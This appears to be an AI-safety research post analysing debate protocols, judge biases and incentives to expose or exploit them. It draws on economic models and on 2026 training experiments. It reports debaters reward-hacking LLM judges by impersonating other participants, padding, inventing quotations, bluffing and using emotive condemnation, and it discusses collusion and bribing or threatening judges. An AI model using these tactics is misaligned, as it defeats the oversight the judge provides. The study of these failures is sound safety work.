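In the model so far, Alice wins 62% of the time whether the judge is unbiased or both debaters exploit the bias fully. The shared bias does no harm to the verdict only because the judge still gives the evidence its full weight. Padding and a shared confident tone can both reduce that weight.

To allow for this, let w be the weight that the judge puts on the evidence, with 1 for a judge who isn't distracted:

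log-odds for Alice = w × t + b × (x_A − x_B)

Suppose Alice has a strong case, with t = 2. An undistracted judge would pick her 88% of the time. When both debaters exploit the bias, w falls to 0.5. The bias terms cancel out, but the log-odds are only 1, so Alice wins 73% of the time. If she warns the judge and this raises w to 0.8, the log-odds become 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. Her chance of winning rises to 82%, even though both sides were using the bias equally.

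This is the main exception to the claim that a debater gains nothing by exposing a shared bias. The claim holds only if the bias doesn't change w, the weight on evidence. If it does, the side with the better case gains from a warning whenever the increase in w, multiplied by that side's edge in evidence, t, is greater than k. In this example, w increases by 0.3 and k is 0.1, so Alice gains if t is above one third.

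Below that level she does not expose the bias, even though it hurts her. Her loss in each such debate is small. At t = one third, she would have a 58% chance of winning with an undistracted judge and has a 54% chance with the distracted one. But such debates may be common, because in the 2018 game both debaters may defend the same answer, and then neither has much of an edge.

Alice can't solve the problem if she alone stops exploiting the bias. Suppose each debater's exploitation lowers w by 0.25. If Alice abstains while Bob continues, w rises to 0.75, but Bob gets the full benefit of the bias. The log-odds are 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 0.5, so her chance of winning falls from 73% to 62%. She does better if she keeps exploiting the bias while warning the judge about it.

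Only the stronger side has this incentive. If Bob gave the same warning, his chance of winning would fall from 27% to 15%. A debater therefore has to know which side is ahead. If it can't tell and gives the warning equally often on both sides, it loses more as Bob than it gains as Alice. Judging this may be hard for language models, which overestimated their own chances of winning in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. In self-play, a model can still learn from the rewards to give warnings only when its evidence is strong.

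The weaker side also has a reason to keep the judge distracted. Kovařík and Carey expect a losing debater to sometimes complicate a debate on purpose to make the outcome more random, as losing players do in Go. They also describe how a dishonest debater can use up the judge's patience by repeatedly raising unlikely problems with the honest debater's case. The honest debater has to spend one or more turns explaining why each problem doesn't matter, and after enough of these exchanges, the judge may give up and go with a first impression.

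So when Alice asks the judge to concentrate on the evidence, Bob may argue against her, because he has as much to lose as she has to gain. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to influence belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. This would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt if it is not.

There is some evidence that paying attention to the argument makes people less susceptible to a bias. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges explained their verdicts on debates in which a bias, such as verbosity, favoured one side. Judges who pointed out a flaw in the reasoning chose the favoured side in 9 of 19 cases (47%), while those who mentioned neither a flaw nor a bias chose it in 104 of 162 (64%). The difference is only about three of the 19 verdicts,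 and careful readers may be harder to sway anyway. Because each bias favoured only one side, the study also doesn't show that a shared bias reduces the weight judges give to evidence.

A judge can also stop attending to evidence without either debater causing it. In abramdemski's thread, Vanessa Kosoy proposed that the judge state the probability that each answer is correct, p1 and p2. The first debater would receive p1 − p2 and the second p2 − p1. Kosoy then noticed that judgement can become biased even in a symmetric debate like this one. As the debaters get better at giving good answers, the judge may get used to high scores and stop scrutinising the arguments.

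A debater can gain by objecting to a complacent judge when the answers deserve different scores. Suppose a careful judge would give them 0.9 and 0.5, so the first debater earns the difference, 0.4. A complacent judge gives 0.95 and 0.85, and the first debater earns only 0.1. That debater would gain by persuading the judge to look more closely. If both answers deserve the same score, the reward is zero with either judge, so neither debater gains by objecting. Kosoy also notes that debaters who give the same answer have no incentive to find flaws in it.

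Kosoy thinks yes-or-no debates avoid this problem because the judge doesn't know beforehand which side is right. For open questions, Kosoy suggests using four models. Two of them see a hidden coin flip that makes one the proponent and the other the opponent, and each writes an answer. The proponent earns the probability the judge gives its answer, and the opponent loses the same amount. The other two models then debate the answers without seeing the result of the flip. The judge can't work out which answer came from the proponent, so it has less reason to trust either in advance. But the debaters could still pad their statements or sound too certain.

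Giving the evidence more weight helps only if the judge can read it correctly. In a forum comment, Irving describes debate as a faster way to carry out a very large evaluation that would otherwise follow every branch of the argument. If people are systematically biased, the full evaluation may already give unsafe results, whatever debate training does. In the model's terms, the judge would then be mistaken about t itself, and raising w would give that mistake more weight.

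### Silence without an agreement

Two debaters who both keep quiet about a bias need not be colluding. Kovařík and Carey observe that in their zero-sum game, any argument that shifts the judge's belief helps one debater and hurts the other, unless both are indifferent. A warning about a shared bias falls under that exception if it doesn't change how the judge weighs the evidence. Even a small disadvantage to giving the warning then makes silence the better choice for each debater separately.

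Kovařík and Carey discuss collusion and flaws in the judge as separate obstacles. They first consider a judge who starts with mistaken beliefs about the world but reasons correctly from there. In the model above, those beliefs add a fixed amount to one side's log-odds, so the other side has a reason to object. Kovařík and Carey then warn that a debater might find a "bug" in a human judge, as it might in the software that runs the debate. A debater might also try to bribe or threaten the judge, and it wouldn't have to be able to follow through as long as the judge believed it could.

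They leave ordinary lies out of most of their analysis because an opponent can point out a lie, and the judge can check it and penalise the liar. A bug that both debaters are using is harder to deal with this way because both would be penalised.

They discuss collusion when they drop the zero-sum assumption. They describe an incentive of "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me", which could arise if both debaters earn a reward when both answers look good, or if both lose when the debate is inconclusive. Each debater then gains from the other's silence. The protocol of Elasky and colleagues could create a similar shared interest, since both debaters can win when the critic agrees with the proposed answer.

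A constant-sum reward removes that shared interest. Two debaters who meet repeatedly might still try to trade favours, each keeping quiet now so that the other keeps quiet later. Irving and colleagues argue that memory of past debates doesn't change optimal play in a zero-sum game, because a debater can do at least as well by treating each debate separately. This removes the motive for a bargain but gives neither debater a reason to warn the judge, so a developer who has ruled out collusion may still find that neither debater mentions a shared bias.

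Economists have described a similar silence among competing firms. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Laibson and Gabaix, 2004) gives the example of banks that attract customers with free gifts and then charge high fees for bounced cheques. A rival could advertise low fees and explain the trick, but customers who understand it would rather stay with their bank, take the gift and avoid the fees. Because explaining the trick gives them no reason to switch, the high fees can persist even when competition is strong and advertising is free. The paper calls this the "curse of debiasing".

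Debaters stay silent for a slightly different reason than firms do. Informed customers gain by staying with the firm that exploits others, whereas an informed judge discounts both sides. In both cases, whoever reveals the trick gives something up and wins no one over. The exception for drowned evidence also has a parallel in markets. Hiding fees makes the market less efficient, which can give a firm a reason to educate its rivals' customers, and the curse applies when customers have close substitutes for the hidden add-on. In a debate, the side with the better case loses votes when the evidence is drowned out, and it can win them back by warning the judge.

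Indifference also affects which habits a debater learns in training. In the first example, a warning lowers Bob's chance of winning by 2.3 percentage points. With eight judge votes per debate, as in the training run by Kenton and colleagues, he loses about a fifth of a vote per debate on average. Training would probably discourage such warnings only slowly, because random variation between votes could easily hide such a small difference. If warnings didn't affect his chance of winning, the reward would neither encourage nor discourage them, and a model that already tended to give them might continue.

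A developer could distinguish indifference from collusion by letting only one debater exploit the bias. If the judge favours headings and bullet points, for example, the developer could forbid one debater to use them. That debater would then gain by telling the judge to ignore formatting. With further training, it should start to give this warning if it had been silent out of indifference, but it might remain silent if it was keeping to an agreement with the other debater.

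## What trained debaters have done with a judge's biases

In 2026, two groups published experiments that trained debaters with a language model as the judge. Both used mathematics, where researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. In both, the critic learned to sway the judge by means that had little to do with mathematics.

### Training with and without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solves about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

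Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two alternatives. In one, Alice wrote solutions for the judge without an opponent. In the other, she earned reward for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit for the other methods. Her accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% without an opponent, 74.7% in debate and 77.3% with the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the alternatives (2.1 of 4.7 points). They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than the method without an opponent, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

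The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without an opponent, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, whereas in debate her accuracy stayed close to its best level. This matters because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training there.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares verdicts with the truth. It uses four counts: correct solutions that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN), and wrong solutions that it accepts (FP) or rejects (TN).

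MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A judge that is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table gives made-up results for 100 solutions, 75 of them correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
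| Fooled by Alice | 74 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 76% | 0.17 |
| Fooled by Bob | 15 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 38% | 0.14 |

When Alice fools the judge, the share of correct verdicts falls only from 85% to 76%, because most solutions are correct. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls much further, and it also falls when Bob persuades the judge to reject nearly everything. Kenton and colleagues treat a decline in MCC during training as reward hacking. MCC declined steadily when Alice had no opponent and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

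Without an opponent, Alice learned to write the other participants' lines herself. She impersonated Bob or the judge in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. In one published example, the problem is to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters that remain after lunch. Alice answered 128, wrongly assuming that the last letter always arrives just before the afternoon's typing begins. She then wrote a passage as Bob, finding no flaws, and another as the judge, following every step. The real judge accepted the answer, even though it had been told that Bob was not in the transcript.

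In debate, Alice's late solutions no longer contained these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Only Alice can gain by forging Bob's approval, and a real Bob can undo the forgery just by disagreeing, without having to tell the judge that anyone has tried to manipulate it. This may partly explain why debate helped, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents.

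Kenton and colleagues repeated the training on a fifth of the problems, and the results suggest why training finds a judge's weaknesses so readily. When Alice was rewarded for correct answers, she did much better on the problems she had practised than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. They suggest that a debater may be able to exploit the same judge error on every question, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular question.

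### When the critic could write at length

In preliminary runs that added Bob without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for length. They add in their post about the work that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words stopped the collapse, and accuracy peaked at similar levels under all three. With 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy held. However, the limits may not leave Bob room to say enough. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will hack the judge unless something restricts them.

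Bob still learned to make some useful criticisms. He often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she had not justified, and the judge found these objections convincing. He also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles occasionally won him a few of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority.

His instructions had little influence on any of this. One version told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Under both versions, he rarely conceded by the end of training, though he often had early on, because conceding earned him nothing.

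Only Alice had a reason to expose Bob's use of length, which she could have done by warning the judge before Bob wrote. Under the model in the previous section, this looks worthwhile because Bob's advantage was large and Alice's solution had no word limit, so she could have included a warning without cutting any evidence.

Kenton and colleagues do not describe Alice giving such a warning. One possible reason is that training can only strengthen things a model already does occasionally, and Alice's instructions told her that the judge might be less capable than she was, but not that it favoured length. Bob's success could also have made a warning harder to learn, because when he wins nearly every debate, Alice's solutions earn almost no reward with or without one.

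### When the critic kept the last word

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic increasingly exploited the judge during training. Wells and colleagues trained debaters built on Qwen3-30B, and the judge was mostly a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. In the shorter of their two protocols, the critic attacked a proposed solution and the judge decided. In the longer one, the proposer answered the critique and then the critic made a closing statement.

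Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, debate produced better proposals than training the proposer alone did, but worse ones than training on the correct answers did. These results come from a single random seed, so part of the difference could be chance.

The judge got worse over the same period. In the longer protocol, its agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The decline was slower and less severe when the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters.

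The critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer protocol, it also learned to first tell the judge that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in the closing statement.

This left the proposer with nothing to answer in its rebuttal and no turn left after the attack. The critic had the last turn, but it was gaining from the exploit. The judge could have noticed the critic's contradiction, since both statements were in the transcript, but the strong language usually persuaded the weaker judge. Wells and colleagues blame the critic's last turn and a reward that never depended on honesty, and they propose changes to the protocol to address both.

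Proposals improved even while the judge was rejecting many correct ones. A possible reason is that Alice learns from differences in reward, so a critic who is equally harsh about every solution may not harm her training much. The table shows this with made-up numbers. Before Bob's rhetoric has any effect, the log-odds that the judge accepts a solution are 2 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Bob then lowers both by the same amount.

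| Effect of Bob's rhetoric on the log-odds | Judge accepts a correct solution | Judge accepts a wrong solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 27% | 61 points |
| −3 | 27% | 2% | 25 points |
| −6 | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.7 points |

In the middle row, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns far more than a wrong one, so Alice can keep improving. In the last row, the difference is so small that eight votes would rarely reveal it. This could explain why accuracy kept rising for Wells and colleagues but collapsed when Kenton and colleagues let Bob write without limit.

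The studies differ in other ways too. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could solve most of the MATH problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the task harder.

How much a critic's exploit matters therefore depends on what the developer wants from the debate. A developer who keeps only Alice's solutions, as Kenton and colleagues intend, might tolerate a critic who makes the judge too harsh, but that critic would be a problem for a developer who relies on the verdicts, for example to decide which solutions to use.

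### Rebuttals before a weakened judge

Kenton and colleagues also tested the version of debate that gives Alice a rebuttal and therefore the last word. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, they found no advantage over the two-move debate. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself and had to rely more on the debaters.

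In the two-move debate, the weakened judge was easily swayed, and Bob took advantage of this by bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, claimed that she had misread the question, and wrote in bold and capital letters. When he did make a valid criticism, it was nearly always about a copying mistake Alice had made.

When Alice had a rebuttal, she responded in the same style, with bold text, capital letters and accusatory language about Bob. Yet the judge's MCC held up best in these debates, less well in two-move debates, and worst when Alice had no opponent. Alice's accuracy followed the same order, and with a rebuttal it nearly matched her accuracy in two-move debates with the standard judge.

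This is the closest either study came to both debaters exploiting the same bias. The outcome fits the earlier model, in which the effects on the judge may roughly cancel out if both sides shout, so the judge decides based on the mathematics.

But the rebuttal also gave the judge Alice's answer to Bob's specific claims, which may have helped more than her tone did. It moved the last word from Bob to Alice, and the judge's instructions changed slightly to tell it to disregard who had spoken last. Kenton and colleagues noticed that the judge paid more attention to mathematical detail when there was a rebuttal, which suggests that the extra information mattered. They call the result a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but acknowledge that they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

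In another experiment, training corrected Alice's dishonesty more than Bob's. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she soon stopped doing so and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. They then also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. Throughout training, he claimed to find arithmetic errors that weren't in her solutions, and the judge often believed him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob, which would happen if his false claims hurt right and wrong solutions equally.

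### Whether a stronger critic helps

If critics learn to sway the judge as well as to find errors, making them better at winning may not improve the proposer's answers. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (Gould et al., 2026) tested this without training any models. It used best-of-N, which means generating several versions of a text and keeping the one with the highest score. This imitates some of the effects of training and lets a researcher strengthen each debater separately.

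For each question, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that the solution was correct after reading each critique. From these scores they calculated what would happen if the critic drew m critiques and used the most damaging one, while the proposer drew n solutions and used the one that best withstood criticism. If N critiques are ranked from least to most damaging, the chance of using the one at rank r is

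(r/N)^m − ((r − 1)/N)^m.

The most damaging of 50 critiques has a 2% chance of being used if the critic draws one critique, and an 18% chance if it draws ten.

The 28 questions in the main experiment were programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped with the puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

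But strengthening the critic made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. Arcadia Alignment considers this inconclusive, because the method becomes noisier as it selects more strongly and could have missed a small benefit. According to a follow-up comment on the post, generating more critiques helped a lot by averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary ones, but very little by favouring the most damaging ones, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

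The results also varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. Stronger selection helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the better critiques included an input that made the program fail. It hurt on a problem where even the strongest critique included no such input.

One of the published critiques shows how selection can reward persuasion and accuracy at the same time. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. The proposed program used a formula guessed from a single example. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and concluded that the formula fitted them, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic considered a centre point with two neighbours and stated that the formula gives 6 steps when the answer is 4. The judge's estimate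 fell to zero.

Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail there. But the true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach one neighbour and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge had to answer with a single word, so it had no room to check the calculation. A precise but mistaken counterexample to a correct program might have persuaded it just as well.

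Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the value of training the critic. In preliminary runs, training Alice against a critic that did not learn worked no better than training her without one, and sometimes worse. The two results may be compatible. Reinforcement learning gives Alice thousands of attempts to learn how to get past a fixed critic, while choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions gives her far fewer. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it can't develop a trick that works on all of them, as reinforcement learning can.

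Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding Bob for leaving the judge with the right verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or opposing her. They kept Alice fixed and used the correct answers to calculate his reward. Bob would therefore gain from exposing a bias whenever doing so made the judge more accurate, even if it helped Alice. He learned only slowly. He could tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained to do so, so the difficulty seems to have been persuading the judge. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to sway. They did not examine Bob's arguments in detail, so it is unclear whether he ever mentioned the judge's biases.

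### Whether any debater told the judge

Kenton and colleagues published five transcripts from their experiments. No debater in them tells the judge that it has a bias or that the opponent is manipulating it.

Two of the transcripts, including the one about the secretary's letters, come from training without an opponent, so nobody could object. In the other three, Alice and Bob argue about the mathematics. In one, Bob correctly points out that Alice has based her answer on a value that can never occur, and the judge rules for him. In another, he accuses her of contradicting herself over a special case, but the judge works through the algebra and finds that she handled it properly.

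The remaining transcript is from a debate that included a rebuttal and was decided by the weakened judge. Bob has found no error, so he only asks the judge to look closely at one of Alice's calculations. Alice replies, "Bob misrepresents my argument," and calls his critique baseless. This is the closest any of the transcripts comes to an accusation of manipulation, but Alice is disputing what Bob wrote about her solution and does not suggest that he is exploiting a weakness in the judge.

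Five transcripts are a small sample, and Kenton and colleagues chose them to illustrate particular behaviours. None comes from the runs in which Bob wrote without limit, where Alice would have had the most to gain from warning the judge. In summarising the rebuttals, they mention accusatory language aimed at Bob, some of which may have gone further than this example. But they describe the debaters' tactics in some detail, including bluffs, false quotations and impersonation, and do not mention a debater warning the judge about any of them.

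The instructions also gave the debaters little opportunity for such a warning. The "Honest Broker" version told Bob to state a single decisive point and then stop, and the rebuttal instructions told Alice to argue against his critique. Instructions affect what a debater tries at first, and a debater that never tries a warning can't learn whether it works. They don't determine what it eventually does, though, since training made Bob ignore his instruction to be honest.

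### Contests between equals

In both studies, the critic's role had advantages that the proposer's lacked, so the experiments test the prediction about symmetric biases only indirectly. A proposer who doesn't point out a critic's exploit gives up a possible gain, which may not be true when the two debaters have equal roles.

An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), did train debaters for equal roles. It used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. The study also trained the judge, and found that its accuracy improved as the debaters became more skilled. This doesn't show whether the debaters were exploiting a bias. If both had learned to exploit one equally, its effects could have cancelled out while their better use of quotations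 made the judge more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues tested a simpler contest between equal competitors. One model wrote two solutions to the same problem, and the judge chose the better one. Neither solution could include comments on the other, so the model had no opportunity to warn the judge. The winner earned 1 and the loser earned 0, which made the game constant-sum, and both solutions could appeal to anything the judge liked. The researchers hoped that the judge would be harder to fool with a correct solution beside a wrong one. But the model learned to hack the judge faster than when each solution was judged alone, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary, and the researchers did not study in detail what the model had learned to write.

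The earlier formula suggests why hacking was faster. Suppose two solutions are equally good and the judge's bias has a strength of 1. If one exploits the bias 0.2 more than the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, it wins 55% of the time. Training therefore favours it, and later solutions have to exploit the bias more to keep up. When the judge scores each solution alone, this pressure eases once both win all eight votes, because they earn the same reward. In a direct comparison, one still has to lose, so the model keeps gaining by pleasing the judge slightly more.

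## Whether a judge has reason to believe an accusation of manipulation

Suppose Bob tells the judge that Alice is manipulating it. If the judge believes him, he is more likely to win whether or not he is right, so the judge can't take the accusation at face value. How much the judge should believe him depends on how often debaters falsely make such accusations and whether the judge can check them.

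### Accusations as cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't itself harm the sender and nothing stops the sender from lying. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose action then affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender reports only a rough range that contains the truth.

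For example, suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a listener tries to guess it. The adviser wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. If the listener trusted precise reports, the adviser would exaggerate them. An equation in Wolitzky's lecture *Cheap Talk* (2024) implies that the adviser can credibly convey at most whether the number is below or above 0.3. The listener then guesses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so an adviser on either side of 0.3 has no reason to lie. If the adviser wanted the guess to be 0.25 or more too high, the listener would learn nothing.

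Wolitzky notes that cheap talk can't inform the receiver if the sender always wants the same one of two actions, and Bob always wants the judge to rule for Bob. His accusation isn't quite cheap talk, because it takes up words he could have used for evidence. But a false accusation takes up as many words as a true one, so this doesn't help the judge tell them apart.

Real debaters may not play perfectly, so their accusations could still carry some information. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

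odds after = odds before × (rate of accusing in manipulated debates ÷ rate of accusing in clean ones)

Suppose Alice manipulates the judge in 50 of 100 debates. If Bob accuses her in 90% of the manipulated debates and 80% of the clean ones, he makes 45 true accusations and 40 false ones. The judge should be 53% confident that an accusation is true, barely more than the 50% it started with. If he instead accuses her in only 10% of the clean debates, he still makes 45 true accusations but only 5 false ones, and the judge should be 90% confident.

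| Accuses in manipulated debates | Accuses in clean debates | Belief after an accusation | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Bob is never silent |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

In the middle row, the judge learns more from Bob's silence than from his accusation, because Bob is rarely silent and is twice as likely to be silent in a clean debate as in a manipulated one. In the first row, the judge learns nothing. The critic that Wells and colleagues trained came to condemn every proposal, so its verdicts were equally uninformative.

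A developer could estimate how often Bob complains with and without manipulation by adding padding to some of Alice's statements and counting his complaints. But the estimates would soon go out of date. If the judge believes accusations, training rewards Bob for making them in debates without manipulation too, and his complaint rate in those debates rises towards the rate in manipulated ones.

How far an accusation should move a judge also depends on what the judge believed beforehand. If training has taught debaters to pad their statements in 95% of debates, the judge should be 95% confident that Bob's opponent has done so before Bob says anything. If debaters make the accusation in 90% of debates where it is true and 10% where it is false, hearing it raises that confidence only to 99%. The judge should also be about as confident that Bob has padded his own statement, which he doesn't mention.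 A rational judge that believes Bob should therefore discount both sides, so he gains little by accusing his opponent.

A warning about a judge's bias is somewhat easier to believe than an accusation of manipulation. A debater gains nothing by warning the judge about a bias that both sides exploit equally, so it has little motive to invent such a bias. But Bob might invent a bias if the warning would hurt Alice more than him. If her case rests on a long proof, he could warn the judge that it is too easily impressed by long proofs.

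Wolitzky describes a receiver who asks two informed senders the same question and, if their answers differ, takes an action that both dislike. Neither sender then gains by lying while the other tells the truth. A judge in a constant-sum debate can't do this, because any verdict that hurts Alice helps Bob. A developer could fine both debaters when they contradict each other about manipulation, but that would give them a shared interest in saying nothing.

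### What the judge can check

The argument so far assumes that Bob can make the accusation whatever Alice has done. But some claims depend on what she wrote. If the judge checks, Bob can't quote a sentence from Alice's statement that repeats an earlier one unless the sentence is there. Economists call information verifiable when the truth limits what the sender can show. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes models of verifiable information and of cheap talk as two extremes, with many possibilities between them.

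An accusation of manipulation is usually only partly verifiable. It claims both that Alice's text has a certain feature and that this feature is swaying the judge, and the judge may be able to check only the first claim. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) reports laboratory experiments on a similar game, in which a sender's message has two parts and the receiver can verify only one.

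The judge can check accusations about some of the four biases described earlier more fully than others. If Bob says the judge favours whoever it reads first, a swap test checks this directly. A single changed verdict is weak evidence, though, because judges also change some verdicts when they reread the same prompt. Several votes in each order would give a clearer answer. Even then, Bob would have shown only that the judge is biased, not that Alice manipulated it, because she didn't choose the order.

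If Bob accuses only Alice of using length to sway the judge, a word count can immediately defeat the accusation by showing that he has written as much as she has. A second verdict on trimmed statements would show whether length swayed the judge, but someone would have to decide which words are padding, and Alice may object that the trimming removed part of her argument.

An accusation that a confident tone swayed the judge is harder to check. The judge can see that Alice wrote "clearly" and "without doubt", but those words are misleading only if her evidence is weaker than they suggest, and the strength of her evidence is what the debate is about. Without a second verdict on a plainly worded version of her argument, the judge has little reason to believe the accusation, because her opponent could make it whether or not it was true.

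An accusation that a debater's writing resembles the judge's own is the hardest to check, because a single debate contains no suitable text for comparison. In self-play, the accusation also can't single out one debater, since the same model wrote both statements. If the debaters come from different model families, a developer could test the judge on many pairs of texts beforehand, but the judge can't do this during a debate.

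Someone also has to run the swap test or get a verdict on the trimmed text. A judge that reads one transcript and returns one verdict can only guess how it would have reacted to a different version. Unless the developer lets a debater's request trigger a second reading, the judge can't check an accusation of manipulation, and a debater can make one just as easily when it is false.

### When asking for a check is informative

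When claims can be checked, the judge can also learn from what a debater leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good news and bad news*, showed that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. The salesman with the best product gains by showing how good it is. Once he has, buyers would underrate the next best product if its salesman stayed quiet, so that salesman shows his too, and so on until only the salesman with the worst product has anything to hide.

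A judge can apply the same reasoning to a bare accusation. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice padded her statement, and Bob accuses her without quoting any padding. Suppose also that Bob quotes the padding whenever he can and makes a bare accusation otherwise. If he could have found a quotation in 80% of the debates where Alice padded, the judge's estimate should fall to 17%. If he could have found one in only 20% of them, it should fall to 44%.

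The more evidence the judge expects Bob to have, the less it should trust him when he offers none. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) proves a general version of this and relates it to the "CSI effect", in which jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. The paper also lists conditions under which silence is weaker evidence against the sender, including when disclosure has a drawback for the sender and when the sender may have no evidence. Both arise in debate, where a 50-word limit leaves little room for quotes and Bob may not know that the judge has a bias.

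Competition between the debaters can reduce the need for this scepticism, but not in every setting. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether rivals who give a decision-maker verifiable information will between them reveal everything relevant. If the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need to know the subject or reason strategically. In other settings, competition works only if the decision-maker also has what they call "a sophisticated skepticism".

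*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the result with the condition that, whatever the truth is, at least one of the parties must want it known. The result seems to favour debate because debaters with a constant-sum reward have completely opposed interests, but opposed interests don't guarantee that this condition holds. It holds for a mistake in Alice's argument, because Bob wants the judge to see it. If both debaters exploit a bias equally, neither gains by exposing it, unless the bias also obscures one side's evidence. The judge therefore can't conclude from the debaters' silence that it has no bias.

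Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition keeps buyers ignorant. Two drug companies can each publish trial results for their own drug or publish nothing. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of consumers. If only one publishes, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both publish, each gets 34%, because some cautious consumers buy only when they have evidence. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so neither publishes. The outcome changes if each company can also publish results for the other's drug, because each then wants to expose its rival. Debaters can expose each other in this way, but only over faults they don't share.

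Their general analysis also assumes that nobody can bury another party's information under useless messages. A padded debate may violate that assumption.

What should the judge make of a debater who asks for a check, for example by saying "cut both statements to 60 words and decide again"? The request is informative if debaters with something to hide avoid making it. That requires the judge to carry out the check often enough, and a failed accusation to cost the accuser something. Suppose a false accusation raises Bob's chance of winning by g if it escapes detection and lowers it by p if the judge catches it, which happens with probability d. He gains on average from making it when

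(1 − d) × g > d × p.

In the earlier model, a successful accusation gained Bob 10 percentage points. If he loses 30 points whenever the judge catches a false accusation, he is worse off on average for making them once the judge catches more than a quarter. Without a penalty, he gains on average unless the judge catches every one.

Without such a penalty, a dishonest debater has several reasons to ask for a check. The judge may never carry it out, and then the request only makes the debater sound honest. An unreliable check makes the verdict more random, which helps the side that expects to lose. The request may also distract the judge from a more damaging point. But if the judge carries out a reliable check, the debater's motives no longer matter, because the judge can rely on the result.

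### Judging an accusation with a biased judgement

When the judge can't check Bob's accusation, it has to assess it with the same judgement that he calls unreliable. If the judge favours long, confident text, it may believe a long, confident accusation for that reason alone. In the experiment described earlier, assertive wording helped answers by 4 to 11 percentage points. If debaters accuse in 90% of manipulated debates and 80% of clean ones, an accusation should move the judge by only 3 points, so assertive wording would move it too far if it helped accusations as much as it helped answers.

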